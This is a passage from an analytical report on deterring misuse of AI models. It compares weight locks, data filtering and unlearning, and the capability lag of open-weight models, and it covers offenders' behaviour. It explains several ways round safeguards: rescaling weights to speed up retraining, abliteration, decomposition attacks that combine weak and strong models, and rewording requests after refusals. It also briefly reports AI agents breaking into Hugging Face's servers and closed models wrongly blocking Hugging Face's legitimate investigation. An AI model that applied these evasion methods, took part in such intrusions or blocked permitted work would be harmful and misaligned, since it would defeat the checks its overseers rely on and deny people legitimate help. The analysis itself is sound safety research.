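Sakamoto and colleagues tested the lock on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, by retraining it on Wikipedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. Each token also took a third more computation in the locked model, so it needed at least $4.8 \times 4/3 = 6.4$ times as much computation overall. It never matched the original's best result. The difference in processor time was 109 times, but Sakamoto and colleagues say this figure overstates the difference for an attacker with well-optimised software.

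The lock also burdens honest users. The locked model scored 36.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, down from 40.3%. Because guessing alone would score 25%, the model lost nearly a quarter of its margin above chance. Sakamoto and colleagues found that longer preparation, or training data closer to the model's original data, narrows such gaps. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the strongest lock made reading a prompt 1.22 to 2.35 times slower, while a shallower one made it only 2–9% slower. The lock also hinders people who retrain the model for harmless purposes as much as it hinders attackers.

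A thief who runs the model as it is pays almost nothing extra. Retraining it costs $\kappa$ times as much as it otherwise would, but the original cost may be very small. A $100 job, for example, would cost $640. Someone with a larger budget can reverse the lock by training ordinary blocks to imitate the thin chains. This costs about as much as locking the model did, but it only has to be done once, because the unlocked version can then be shared. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that doing this efficiently takes data similar to the developer's own, which outsiders lack. A thief who broke into the developer's systems might be able to steal that data too.

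### Removing dangerous knowledge before a theft

Developers can also limit a model's dangerous knowledge, which requires no key or trap. They can *filter* the training data, removing documents on the dangerous subject before training, or use *unlearning* to suppress the knowledge after the model has learned it. Both methods would affect a thief who only runs the model, while self-destruction and DLR-Lock do not.

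In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data. A program searched each document for terms linked to biological threats. In the stricter version, it discarded any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

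The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They also substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training were more than ten times easier to overcome. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search engine. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering combined with other safeguards, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

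These models were also fairly weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version could answer half the WMDP questions on hazardous biology. Casper and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how a developer could filter out knowledge of cyberattacks without losing closely related knowledge of how to defend against them.

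In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much retraining it takes to restore missing knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of four sizes on data with the most medical fifth removed. In some models, they also suppressed medical knowledge throughout training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the data.

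| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of medical text needed to catch up with the unfiltered model.*

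In the largest model, suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after training added little. The trend is encouraging for the defender, since the models people would want to steal are far larger than these. Even so, the attack needed only 2.09 million tokens of retraining, about 0.01% of the text on which the largest model originally trained. Anyone who can run a model of that size can afford this much retraining.

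Filtering looks far weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in O'Brien and colleagues' work, where the filtered models still resisted retraining after 300 million tokens. But the two studies used different subjects and tests. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers is probably easier than learning to answer hard biology questions, so an attacker could reach Glarou and Jaggi's target while still lacking much of the knowledge. Their suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, even when retraining continued well past the target.

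### Why missing knowledge is no guarantee

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the idea that a model is hard to retrain if it lacks information about the task. In their extreme example, a model multiplies its input by a number $a$, and the right answer is always the input itself. When $a = 0$, the model always outputs zero, so its answers carry no information about the task. But one training step of the right size sets $a$ to 1, which makes the model's answers perfect.

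How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights are arranged. Language models compare words by multiplying two sets of numbers, known as queries and keys (these have nothing to do with the secret keys of a lock). If $q$ and $k$ are a query and a key, then

$$(\alpha q) \cdot (k/\alpha) = q \cdot k$$

for any positive number $\alpha$. An attacker can therefore scale up the weights behind the queries and scale down those behind the keys without changing any of the model's answers. Training does change. In the simplest form of training, the effective steps become $\alpha^2$ times smaller for the query weights and $\alpha^2$ times larger for the key weights. With $\alpha = 8$, that is a factor of 64 in each direction. The rescaling needs no data and only a single pass over the weights.

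Rosati and colleagues tried this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, retraining them on questions about hazardous biology. The table gives accuracy after 293 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled with $\alpha = 8$ | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions it had trained on. On new questions, which matter more to someone who wants to use the knowledge, rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6. The remaining gap could be a lasting benefit of filtering or chance, given how much the three runs varied.

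They also rescaled the unfiltered model the other way, which made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They suggest that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once an attacker can choose how the weights are arranged. That conclusion seems too strong for 293 steps and three runs, when the original tests ran for 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper they say more carefully that their result limits what a developer can certify, not how useful filtering or unlearning may be. A developer who wants to promise that retraining will take a certain effort has to test the arrangement that lets an attacker retrain the model fastest.

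### What a criminal, a rival and a state would be left with

None of these studies observed real thieves, so any comparison of what different thieves would get has to be inferred from each design's assumptions about the attacker's aims and resources.

| Defence | Criminal group | Commercial rival | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key lock | Nothing usable, unless someone leaks the key | Possibly a working model, after costly repair | Probably a working model in time |
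| Costly retraining | The model as it is | The model, and the means to unlock it | The model, and the means to unlock it |
| Removed knowledge | The model without the dangerous subject | Almost everything it wants | The model, plus any knowledge it can add |

Criminals' aims vary the most. Wang and colleagues mention unauthorised commercial services and resale, both of which require a model that works well in general. A key lock would stop that business, but filtering out biology would hardly affect it. Against a group that wants help with a biological weapon, filtering may matter more than a lock because it still works if the key leaks. The group could try to fill the gap with published papers, but it would have to know which ones to look for and notice when the model got them wrong.

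A commercial rival would mostly want the model's general ability, which filtering is designed to preserve. It would also have its own engineers, computers and training data. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power could replace the block that LLA protects by training a new one to imitate it. Sakamoto and colleagues do not consider attackers who could afford to train or copy a comparable model, a group that might well include a serious rival. But a rival with those resources probably already has a model close to the stolen one, so it has less to gain from using it. It also risks a lawsuit if anyone recognises the stolen model in its products.

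A state may place a very high value on a small advantage, and it can attack the assumptions behind a lock. It could recruit an employee, or take apart a chip to read the key. AdaLoc and LLA rely on hardware security to prevent the key from being read this way. Filtering might slow down a state that lacks specialists in the subject, but one with an established weapons programme could supply the missing knowledge itself.

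A lock's value also depends on whether the thief shares an unlocked copy. A state, a rival or a criminal selling access has good reason to keep the copy secret, and if they do, the lock still protects the model from everyone else. If the copy reaches people who would post it publicly, as others did with the first Llama model on 4chan, the lock no longer offers any protection. But any knowledge the developer filtered out is still missing until someone retrains the model and shares that version too.

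## Are weaker, unprotected models good enough for an attacker?

Someone who can't jailbreak a guarded model or unlock a stolen one can fall back on plenty of free models. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 *abliterated* models, whose weights people had edited to remove refusals. The report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, gave a figure of about 600 for 2024. A later article, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated".

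The developer of one free abliteration tool told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and had downloaded them 13 million times. The newspaper used the tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

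These numbers are a poor measure of how many people misuse such models. The developer supplied the download figures himself, one model may appear in several versions, and one person can download many. People also run the models on their own machines, where nobody else can see what they ask. But the models are easy to get. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

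An attacker may not need a weaker, unprotected model, because the safeguards on some leading open-weight models hardly work as released. One example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques. The testing company Irregular gave it 13 hacking scenarios and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic also made an abliterated version, meaning one altered to stop it refusing requests, which could still do most of its normal tasks.

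Running the model is harder than unlocking it. A $400 laptop can run a small abliterated model, but GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters. Attackers can therefore run a small model privately or rent computers for a large one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier than that. Renting leaves a trail that using a private machine doesn't, but the price is unlikely to deter anyone. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for a Claude Opus model.

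### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of about three months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares only the hacking skills of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of earlier closed models. The Institute used simulated attacks on whole networks and 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from the level of technically minded beginners to that of experts with ten years' experience. It found a lag of 4–7 months, down from the 6–10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January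 and September 2025.

The newest estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026).

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
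| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | Best available | About 7 |

Anthropic's testing places GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier than Barry's estimate does. If that estimate counts back from August, the model is about as good at hacking as the best closed models of January or February 2026. But when Anthropic tested it on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Both results could be right, since a model can nearly match the best models at one skill and be further behind on average. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unguarded models are dangerous, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the result.

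On some tasks there may be no lag. In November 2026, the security company A Security tested seven models on finding flaws it had planted in specially built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model each found 86% per run. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and each model had only three runs.

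A Security built its applications from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in existing open-source programs, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code. A model may therefore look more skilled on well-known software than it would be on a company's private software.

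### Why a lag in months is not enough

A lag of four months means that a closed model reached the same level four months earlier. It doesn't measure how much closed models have improved since. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before, but Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

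The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so an attacker who is "four months behind" may be missing eight months of progress.

Neither number shows which harmful tasks a free model can do. In the decision model, a substitute could pass the minimum capability for a task by gaining one more point. The best free model could pass that minimum even if the average lag stayed the same.

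Something like this seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, covers another Chinese model, which was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. The UK Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 V8 flaws. It scored 32%, according to CAISI, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. GLM-5.3 came out the following month and completed exploits on the same benchmark about as often as Mythos Preview.

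The best closed models also sometimes improve suddenly. The UK Institute says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both tested in April 2026, brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability it has seen. It warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### When weaker means slightly worse, and when it means useless

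For bulk fraud, a weaker model is probably almost as useful to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common it is. If messages from a guarded model would fool 10 people in every 10,000, and messages from a free one would fool 9, a fraudster could make up the difference by sending 11% more messages. Degrading the guarded model would then hardly affect the number of victims.

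Weaker models can also be good enough for writing exploits, because attackers can test each attempt and keep trying. On the V8 tests, GLM-5.3 needed about eight attempts per success (12%) and Mythos Preview about seven (14%). These are averages, and some flaws may have been far easier to exploit than others. Because retrying is so easy, this difference makes GLM-5.3 only slightly less useful to an attacker.

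Repeated attempts don't help if a model's success rate is zero. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none of them. An attacker with time to keep trying gains more from a rise from 0% to 4% than from a rise from 4% to 8%.

Capability has its most abrupt effect in a long attack, where each step depends on the one before. The UK Institute's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and attacking it involves 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the Institute reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, while Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 later became the second model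 to finish one of the Institute's simulated attacks.

If an attacker's goal is at the end, completing half the steps gives them less than half the value. Partial progress may still be useful, since they might find something to steal on the way or continue by hand. But an attacker who relied entirely on the model would sometimes have reached that goal with Mythos Preview, and probably not with Opus 4.6.

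GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. So when the Institute published these results in July, none of the open-weight models it had tested was a good substitute for an attacker who wanted to carry out an entire network attack. If compromising Mythos Preview had reduced it to the level of Opus 4.6, that would probably have prevented such an attack, even though the lag was only a few months.

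The simulated network is easier than a real one in that it has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes it might still fail against a well-defended company. The Institute also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, a human who keeps track of the plan could get much further with the model.

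GLM-5.3 has narrowed this gap too. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own tools. Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. A free model can now finish some attacks with several stages that depend on one another, though GLM-5.3 might still stall on "The Last Ones", since Irregular's scenarios differ from the Institute's.

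### Answers are not always enough

In biology, good answers from a model may not be enough for an attacker to succeed in the lab. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. But in a trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, giving novices access to mid-2025 models for laboratory work made no significant difference on the main measure of success. The result was too uncertain to rule out a worthwhile benefit, so it is weak evidence that the models were useless.

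Free models have since roughly caught up with the ones in the trial. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. If the trial's main result is right and the index is a fair guide to laboratory help, a novice in spring 2026 would have gained little from either the free model or a guarded model from the previous summer, so degrading the guarded model would have prevented very little harm. The trial doesn't settle what newer models can do for a novice, or what any of these models can do for someone who already has laboratory training.

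The UK Institute cautions against applying its estimate of the lag for hacking to other abilities. The novice trial suggests one reason, which is that a model can do the work of hacking and test the result itself, but somebody still has to do laboratory work by hand.

### Using a weak model and a strong one together

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who combine a guarded model with an unguarded one instead of choosing between them. The attacker has a weak model that never refuses and ordinary access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. To complete a harmful task without being refused or noticed, the attacker asks the strong model questions that look harmless, then uses the weak model to apply the answers to the harmful task. This is called a *decomposition attack*. The defender runs the strong model and can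 keep a record of each user's requests.

Brown and colleagues measure how much the strong model adds. If $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that the weak model completes alone, then the *misuse uplift* is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

This is close to the comparison in the decision model, where an attacker gains only what a guarded model offers beyond the substitute. Most earlier tests of harmful requests can't measure that gain, because a weak model can already answer the questions. Brown and colleagues therefore started with 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that weak models usually got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that three strong, compliant models answered the same way. They treated that shared answer as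 correct. Only 50 biology questions remained, all multiple-choice.

The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as guessing. The table compares asking the strong model directly, the most successful of four jailbreaks, and Brown and colleagues' version of combined use.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combined with the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
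| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

*Share of harmful biology questions answered correctly.*

Combined use made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered only about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the harmless-looking ones. Combined use also beat the best jailbreak by 12 points on o3. With the other five models, jailbreaking worked about as well as combined use or better.

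An attacker who uses a strong model through a weak one still loses some ability. On harmless questions, which the strong model will answer directly, going through the weak model gave worse results than asking the strong model. This loss resembles the jailbreak tax, and an attacker has no reason to accept it unless the safeguards leave no easier route.

This attack is a problem for the idea of degrading a compromised model, because nobody compromises the strong model. Its weights are unchanged and it never answers a question it should have refused, so nothing would trigger a trap in the weights. Switching to a weaker model could still work, but only if a monitor recognised that the harmless-looking questions were part of something harmful.

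Combined use also changes the calculation in the decision model. In the face-value example, a 20% loss deterred an attacker who could fall back on a free model with a capability of 70. Suppose that combining the two models gives a capability of 80 at no extra cost. A loss of only 10% would then deter the attacker, so the developer would see fewer jailbreaks, but the deterred attacker would have a capability of 80 instead of 70.

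Monitoring individual requests doesn't help much. Brown and colleagues score a detector by how often it would rank a harmful request above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A standard detector scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on combined use. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Looking at a user's most suspicious past requests together helped more, raising a larger detector's score from 0.71 to 0.86. This works only if the company can link the requests to one person, and attackers who anticipated the method could still cause it to flag many innocent users.

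The test is small and uses old models. An attacker could now pair a guarded model with an unprotected model far better than Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker would then need less help from the guarded model, so a monitor would have fewer suspicious requests to find.

### How long the advantage lasts

According to Fasano and colleagues, Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted about five months. Past leads have varied widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4. The first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Developers of open-weight models can also delay releasing the weights, but perhaps not for long. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety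 checks.

A safeguard that degrades a compromised model can protect only what remains of that model's lead over free ones. If someone jailbreaks a new model one month after its release and a free equivalent arrives five months after release, the safeguard delays that person by four months. By then, though, the developer may have a newer model that can do things no free model can, so guarded models may always lead on some tasks even though their lead on any particular task is temporary.

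Defenders can find and fix many flaws in a few months. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. After getting access, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reported that even the older Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

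This head start came from restricting access to the model. Degradation on compromise would protect it even if someone got past the restrictions, because the model they obtained would be less capable than the defenders'.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do the same with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, producing exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A fix is therefore safer if it reaches users while only guarded models can build exploits this way.

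How much a delay is worth depends on how fast defenders use it. Suppose the number of computers without a certain fix halves every $h$ months. After a delay of $t$ months, the share still exposed is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

If $h$ is two months, a five-month delay leaves 18% of the computers exposed. If $h$ is a year, it leaves 75%. Both values of $h$ are invented. For a browser that updates itself, the share may be below 18%, while for a hospital with old equipment it may be closer to 75%.

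The people who most need the extra time may thus benefit least from it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. In the same article, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

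Delangue's company, Hugging Face, had reason to want an unguarded model after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. It tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

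## Do real offenders give up or move to an easier target?

The studies of jailbreaks, self-destructing models and locks measured what happens to models, but none measured whether anyone decided against an attack because the model would be less capable afterwards. A direct test would compare the number of attempts before and after a developer announced such a safeguard, or between two similar models when only one had it. Researchers would also have to find out what the people who stayed away did instead. A developer could count attempts in its own logs, but it can't follow people to other companies' models or to models run on private computers.

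The indirect evidence comes from people who have misused AI, and from car thieves, phone thieves and terrorists whose usual targets became harder to attack or less rewarding.

### Offenders who stayed with a guarded model

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the operators went to considerable trouble to use Claude even though they could have downloaded a free model. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so staff of Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that customers use to reach Claude, for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The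 hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. It has since found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Exposure of the first campaign evidently didn't deter the others, and publicly available attack software now handles much of the setup.

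After stealing keys from an AI vendor, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Anthropic model, a version of Claude better than the models on sale. More than a dozen approaches failed. This is fairly good evidence that some offenders value extra capability, but the keys stolen along the way were also worth money, so the effort doesn't show how much the criminal valued the unreleased model alone.

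After a refusal, people often changed the request and carried on. When Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, a Russian operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The builders of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording until Claude helped with parts of what it had refused. These operators accepted a worse result from Claude even though a model without safeguards would have complied.

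Their loyalty to Claude may have had little to do with its ability. A stolen key makes a closed model free, while a large open-weight model needs rented computers. Anthropic adds that the key's rightful owner appears responsible for whatever the thief does. Most of the attacks were also routine, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and a somewhat weaker model might have handled much of that work. (Finding new software flaws may be an exception. One group in China used Claude to produce more than a dozen possible ones in a month.)

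In the decision model, a stolen key brings $k$ close to zero, so even a small advantage over the substitute makes the AI model worth misusing. If Claude's advantage was small, a small capability loss would have sent these attackers to a substitute almost as capable as Claude had been.

Safeguards sometimes had little to do with offenders' choices. Anthropic (2025) reported that North Korean operatives used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. Much of that work probably looked like ordinary office work, so it would have triggered neither a refusal nor a trap.

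### Offenders who moved

Some evidence suggests that offenders move between guarded models. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found a campaign using Claude to produce fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. The operator may have moved after OpenAI intervened, or may have used both services all along.

A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group in the market for stolen access sold what it called discounted access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different AI model and stole their Claude logins. Customers wanted Claude, but the group evidently expected them to accept the substitute long enough for the theft to work. Not all of these customers were offenders, since cheap access appeals to honest people too.

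In one well-documented case, Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, switched to an open-weight model when closed models blocked its investigation. An attacker with a task to finish and a substitute that could do it would have the same reasons to switch, but probably nobody would write about it.

### No cyberattacks found on the strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Across all seven kinds of harm it investigated, the only misuse it found of these models was one case of illicit *distillation* (training another model on their answers). The other offenders used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

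Deterrence would produce roughly this pattern. Fable 5 sends flagged hacking requests to an Opus model, so a hacker gains little by choosing it over Opus. If hackers knew this and stayed away, the prospect of a weaker model deterred them from using Fable, but not from misuse, since they carried on with Opus.

Other explanations fit as well. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so hackers could have misused it for less than three of the nine months, and only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Some hackers may have tried Fable and been switched to Opus when the classifiers caught them. Others may have succeeded without Anthropic noticing. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to publish how many accounts tried to use Fable for an attack and what those accounts did after the switch.

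### Scientists who hid their purpose

The biology cases Anthropic published in September 2026 are harder to interpret, because the people involved may not have been offenders. McPhillips reported for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company described five cases in which users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have involved *gain-of-function* research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Anthropic banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

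According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic described the people involved as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. A scientist in a blocked country might well hide their location just to use a good research tool. The cases show that people with advanced training will work around restrictions to reach a guarded model, but not what someone planning a biological attack would do. Such a person has much stronger reasons to prefer a model that keeps no records.

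### Why the published cases mislead

All of these cases come from companies that can watch what people do with their models. CBS News points out that Anthropic could detect the biology work partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, whereas people can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Suppose 90 of 100 groups misusing AI run open-weight models privately. Even if Anthropic investigated the other ten perfectly, its published cases would look the same whether or not the 90 existed.

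People who give up are even harder to count. Someone who reads that Fable 5 switches to a weaker model and never opens an account leaves no record. Someone who tries a jailbreak once, gets a poor answer and leaves looks much like a customer who lost interest. Threat reports therefore mostly describe people whom safeguards failed to deter, and a developer could deter thousands of others without changing the reports. An attacker who is saving a jailbreak for a better model also leaves no record.

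The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them because they were notable or new. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 but described at most a few dozen operations in detail (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the bans had nothing to do with serious harm, since the company can also ban people for using Claude from an unsupported country. Careful offenders may also be missing from the published cases, because companies can't report those they don't detect.

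The cases are good evidence that guarded models still attract some serious offenders, but we can't tell from them what share of offenders this is or whether it is rising or falling.

### Car thieves and the engine immobiliser

Crime researchers can observe much more, because owners report stolen property whether or not it was protected. In *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), van Ours and Vollaard studied a device that stops a car from starting without its key. This prevents hot-wiring, which had been a common way to steal cars. The European Union required the device in all new cars from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998.

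The rule makes a good natural experiment because protection depended on when a manufacturer built the car, and had nothing to do with how attractive the car was to thieves. Van Ours and Vollaard used Dutch records of thefts from 1995 to 2008 for 24 car models. For cars of model $m$ and age $a$ in year $t$, they estimated the theft rate $y$ from

$$\ln y_{t,a,m} = \beta I_{t,a,m} + \gamma D_{t,a,m} + \alpha_t + \alpha_a + \alpha_m + \alpha_c + \varepsilon_{t,a,m}$$

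$I$ is the share of these cars with an immobiliser as standard. $D$ is 1 for unprotected cars once protected ones were on the market, and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures displacement. The $\alpha$ terms allow for differences between calendar years, ages, models and years of manufacture, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term.

Van Ours and Vollaard found $\beta=-0.46$ and $\gamma=0.26$, so the gap between the two kinds of car, once both were on the road, was 0.72. Because these are changes in a logarithm, that gap is a reduction of $1-e^{-0.72}$, or about 51%, rather than the 72% they describe. The raw figures show a similar reduction, with 1.87 thefts a year per 1,000 protected cars and 3.89 per 1,000 unprotected ones.

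Part of that gap came from displacement. Converted in the same way, the estimates are a 37% fall for protected cars and a 30% rise for unprotected ones. The 30% figure is imprecise, and the data are compatible with almost no displacement or with about twice the estimated amount.

Van Ours and Vollaard take 46% as the overall fall in car theft. That looks too high for the years when many cars had no immobiliser, because $\beta$ describes only the protected cars. Suppose half of all cars have the device and every car was equally at risk before. For every 100 thefts before, there would now be about 96, because thieves would move to the unprotected half. Given the uncertainty about displacement, the figure could be anywhere from about 75 to 124. Once every car has the device, the figure falls to about 63, as long as thieves who run out of unprotected cars don't go back to the protected ones.

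The immobiliser did the most for cheap cars:

| Type of car | Example | Estimated fall in theft |
|---|---|---|
| City | Renault Twingo | 49% |
| Economy | Opel Corsa | 53% |
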